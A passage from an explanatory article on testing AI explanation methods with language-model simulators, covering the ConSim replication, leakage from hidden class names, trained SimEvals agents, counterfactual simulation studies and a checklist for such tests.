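| Important words in each example (LIME) | Gain | No reliable change | No reliable change | Loss |
| Rationale for each example | No reliable change | No reliable change | No reliable change | Loss |

All the reliable drops in score came from Llama, whose remaining score also fell, though not reliably. A researcher who had tested only Llama would have concluded that explanations do harm, while one who had tested only Phi-4 would have concluded that concepts help and nothing else has an effect.

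Poché and colleagues suggest that Llama's results could be dismissed because it was the weakest of the four models, and they recommend using better ones. This makes sense for testing whether an explanation contains useful information, but it is risky for detecting harm, because extra material may confuse mainly the readers who find a task difficult. Llama's highest average came from the prompt that gave examples without explanations, so it could do the basic task and lost accuracy when explanations were added. Excluding Llama would remove the experiment's clearest evidence of harm.

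### Solving the task instead of simulating the model

The simulators Qwen, Gemma and Phi-4 agreed with one another on about 85% of their predictions. Their small gains could mean that the concepts, highlighted words and rationales contained little useful information. Poché and colleagues think it more plausible that the simulators mostly classified the texts on their own and made little use of the task model's behavior.

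The evidence comes partly from the barest prompt, which describes the task and names the classes but includes no examples, outputs or explanations. Simulators had no information about the task model, yet their predictions matched its outputs more than 70% of the time on several datasets. Let a be the share of the task model's correct outputs that a simulator matches, and b the share of its errors. Since each kind makes up half of the test,

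score = (a + b) ÷ 2.

A simulator that always named the true class would match all of the model's correct outputs and none of its errors. The score is the average of those two rates, so it would score 50%. To score 70%, a simulator that matches every correct output also has to match 40% of the errors, despite knowing nothing about the model. If it matches only 90% of the correct outputs, it has to match half of the errors.

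Some texts mislead almost any classifier. If a surgeon's biography is mostly about general patient care, both the task model and the simulator may answer "physician". The simulator is then scored as having predicted the error, although it only made the same mistake.

The IMDB reviews show what happens when the simulator rarely makes mistakes. There are only two classes, so whenever the task model is wrong, a simulator matches it only by being wrong too. If the simulator names the true class for a share g of the reviews that the task model got right, and a share h of those it got wrong, then

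score = (g + 1 − h) ÷ 2.

When g and h are equal, the score is 50%, no matter how well the simulator judges film reviews. Given only the class names, every simulator agreed with the true labels more than 90% of the time, and agreement stayed at or above 90% when the prompt also included the concepts for each class. Across all the prompts, the simulators agreed with the task model 45% to 53% of the time, so they learned almost nothing about it.

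Other results fit the same account. Averaged over simulators and datasets, any two kinds of prompt led to the same prediction between 77% and 90% of the time, so adding examples or explanations often didn't change the prediction. Explanations helped most clearly on GoEmotions, where the categories are hard to tell apart and a simulator's own predictions are less reliable. Poché and colleagues also tried explicitly telling the simulator to reproduce another classifier's output even when its own prediction differed, which generally lowered the scores.

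None of this proves that the simulators ignored the explanations, and Poché and colleagues don't claim it does. Giving the simulators the altered explanations proposed for human studies would test this more directly and cost little. If flipping every plus and minus sign in the explanations left a simulator's predictions unchanged, it could not have been using the signs.

### When an explanation reveals the hidden class names

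Hiding the class names makes it harder for simulators to solve the task themselves, but an explanation can then raise the score just by revealing which class is which.

Suppose there are three classes, and a simulator's own classification of the texts agrees with the task model's on 65% of the test inputs. If the class names are hidden and the simulator gets no examples, it has no way to match labels to classes, so its score falls to about 33%. An explanation that links surgical words to "Class_0", and other suitable words to the other two labels, brings the score back to 65%. The 32-point gain only restores what was lost by hiding the names, and the explanation adds no information about the task model's habits.

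Adding examples to the prompt reduces this effect but may not remove it. A simulator can try to work out which name is which by comparing the example texts with the task model's outputs. But about half of those outputs are errors, which makes the examples unreliable, so an explanation can still help by confirming the names.

To measure the problem, Poché and colleagues built a baseline called classes-as-concepts, in which each concept is one of the classes. When the class names were visible, the prompt included only useless links, such as the concept "surgeon" supporting the class "surgeon", and scores differed by only 0.2 points from those with no explanation. When the names were hidden, the prompt linked "surgeon" to "Class_0", and the baseline beat every decomposition. It scored 2.2 points higher than the sparse autoencoder and 13.8 points higher than no explanation.

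So an explanation that only translates the class names can outscore every attempt to describe the task model's internal concepts. Removing the class names from the concept labels would not solve this, because a synonym or a list of surgical instruments would still reveal the class. A better approach is to use classes-as-concepts as the baseline when names are hidden, and to count only an explanation's improvement over it. In this experiment, no decomposition improved on that baseline.

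### Reading the PCA result again

*ConSim* showed the class names in half of its explanation prompts and hid them in the other half, and the average loss of 1.8 points for PCA combines the two. The simulator could answer without using the concepts when the names were visible, but hiding them made the score favour decompositions whose labels each point clearly to one class.

PCA is badly suited to revealing class names. Its components often mix properties, and each has a positive and a negative end, so a list of scholarly words might be linked to one occupation with a plus sign and to another with a minus sign. Those links could be accurate but still make it hard to tell which occupation is "Class_0". PCA may therefore rank low only because its concepts are hard to match to class names.

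The replication also offers little support for the claim that PCA is worse than no explanation. With hidden names, classes-as-concepts had its largest lead, 13.8 points, over no explanation, so PCA and SVD did at least as well as no explanation on average. With visible names, no two methods differed by much more than two points. If the two kinds of prompt count equally, PCA was at most slightly more than one point worse than no explanation overall, and it may have been better.

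This calculation applies to one simulator, Qwen-3.5-9B, and to the revised prompts from Poché and colleagues' replication. The mix of datasets may also have favoured PCA, since four of the ten settings used biographies, where PCA had beaten no explanation in the original experiment. PCA has now performed poorly relative to the other decompositions with different task models, prompts and simulators, but it has done worse than no explanation much less consistently.

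### Training a simulator for each explanation

The simulators so far were general-purpose language models that read the explanation in a prompt. With SimEvals, a 2022 framework by Chen and colleagues, a researcher instead trains a small model from scratch on the explanations she wants to test.

The researcher first builds a dataset of what a human participant would see, such as an input with its LIME explanation, and pairs each item with the correct answer to the question participants would face. She then trains a model, called an agent, to predict these answers and measures its accuracy on new items. She trains a separate agent for each explanation method she wants to compare.

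The agent can also predict things other than the task model's output. In one version of the test, it predicts whether the task model's score would rise if one feature increased. In another, it predicts whether the task model's training data contained a systematic error, such as missing values replaced with the average.

Chen and colleagues report that when two explanations led to significantly different accuracy for agents, people showed a similar significant difference. They recommend using agents to choose which explanations to test on people, not to replace the human test. Their agents do not model the biases that affect human judgement.

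Testing with a trained agent can show that an explanation is useless but will often fail to show that it is misleading, because the test measures whether the explanation contains information that someone could extract with enough practice. Suppose a fault in an explanation method reverses every sign, so that a plus marks a concept that counts against the class. A person who takes the signs at face value will predict the wrong outputs. An agent trained on thousands of these explanations, together with the right answers, will learn that a plus means "less likely" and do just as well as if the signs were correct. An agent can also learn to ignore a placebo explanation.

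*Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) uses trained agents to compare three kinds of highlighting. The task models decide whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. The highlights mark single words, pairs of words, or pairs of phrases that link the two texts. One agent trains with the highlights and another without them, and the score is the difference in their F1, a measure of accuracy that combines precision and recall.

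Pairs of phrases gave the best result in nine of twelve comparisons and improved F1 by up to 7.9 points. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis submitted in July 2026, reprints this study as a chapter, so the score in the thesis is not independent confirmation.

The agents also saw highlights for the test inputs, which risks label leakage because the choice of highlighted words can itself be a clue to the answer. If a method tends to highlight "not" when the task model answers "contradiction", an agent can learn to read the answer from the highlighting. Sun and colleagues consider the highlights safe because they only mark words already in the text, but some of the 7.9 points could come from such patterns. They cite Pruthi and colleagues (2022), who found a positive correlation between agents' scores and human evaluations, but this doesn't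 show how much of the 7.9-point gain would carry over to people.

### Predicting the answer to a different question

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compares explanations for three language models that answered questions about Wikipedia passages. It uses counterfactual simulation, in which a simulator uses an explanation of a model's answer to one question to predict the model's answer to another. The simulator was GPT-5-mini. The test used 1,204 pairs of questions, with both questions in a pair about the same passage, and included some questions that the passage could not answer. The table shows how much each explanation changed the share of answers that GPT-5-mini predicted exactly, in percentage points.

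| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Justification written after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Influential text, reworded by a language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

The negative figures are too small to count as evidence of harm. Even the largest, for Mistral, is a net loss of only 13 questions out of 1,204. That loss would not be statistically significant if the explanation had changed the outcome for 45 or more questions.

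In the fourth row, a language model reworded the same kind of evidence that the plain templates used, with instructions to add nothing. Its explanations were more fluent but much less useful than quoting the most influential sentence.

Much of the large gain from step-by-step reasoning also appears when the reasoning comes from a different model. Hong and Roth gave the simulator one model's reasoning and asked it to predict another model's answer. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points, about three quarters as much. The reasoning mostly helped the simulator understand the passage and the questions. This helped it predict any of the three models, since they all had the task of answering the same questions correctly.

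Two printed examples show how an explanation can help or mislead a simulator. In one, the follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning already included a statement that the passage did not mention this office. The simulator correctly switched from a date to "no answer". In the other, the question was who had killed a ruler called Tugh Temür. According to the reasoning, El Temür had supposedly killed someone else, Kusala. The simulator changed its prediction from El Temür to "no answer", which appears to be correct, but the task model had answered El Temür. The explanation led the simulator away from the model's answer, which is the same error a simulator makes when it solves the task itself.

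The kind of follow-up question matters too. In their earlier study, Hong and Roth took yes-or-no questions that needed general knowledge and changed them in seven ways. Replacing a key term often produced the largest gains for the weaker simulator, while changing words such as "some" to "all" was among the most effective changes for the stronger one. The study found no clear advantage for step-by-step reasoning over justifications written afterwards.

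Simulators also tended to repeat the task model's original answer. When that answer was wrong, GPT-4's explanations reduced the repetition by 20 to 30 points on follow-up questions written by language models, but by no more than 15 points on questions changed in other ways. The choice of follow-up questions could therefore make the same explanation look more or less useful.

### A checklist for tests with language models

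Most of these checks come from the recommendations of Poché and colleagues, with additions for detecting harm.

1. Oversample the task model's errors, and report accuracy on errors and correct outputs separately.
2. Include a leakage baseline, such as classes-as-concepts, whenever the class names are hidden. For explanations written by a language model, another model's explanation of the same answer can serve a similar purpose.
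3. Use several simulators and report each one's results. Do not exclude a simulator because its accuracy fell with the explanation.
4. Choose tasks that are hard or new to the simulator. A prompt with only the class names is a quick check, because a score well above chance means that the simulator can match the task model without learning anything about it.
5. Report the size of each effect in percentage points, with an interval, and use enough draws of texts to make it stable. With tens of thousands of predictions, a difference of one point can be significant and still make no practical difference.
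6. Confirm the important comparisons with people, including a group that sees no explanation. Language models can narrow a long list of explanations to two or three, which makes the human study affordable.
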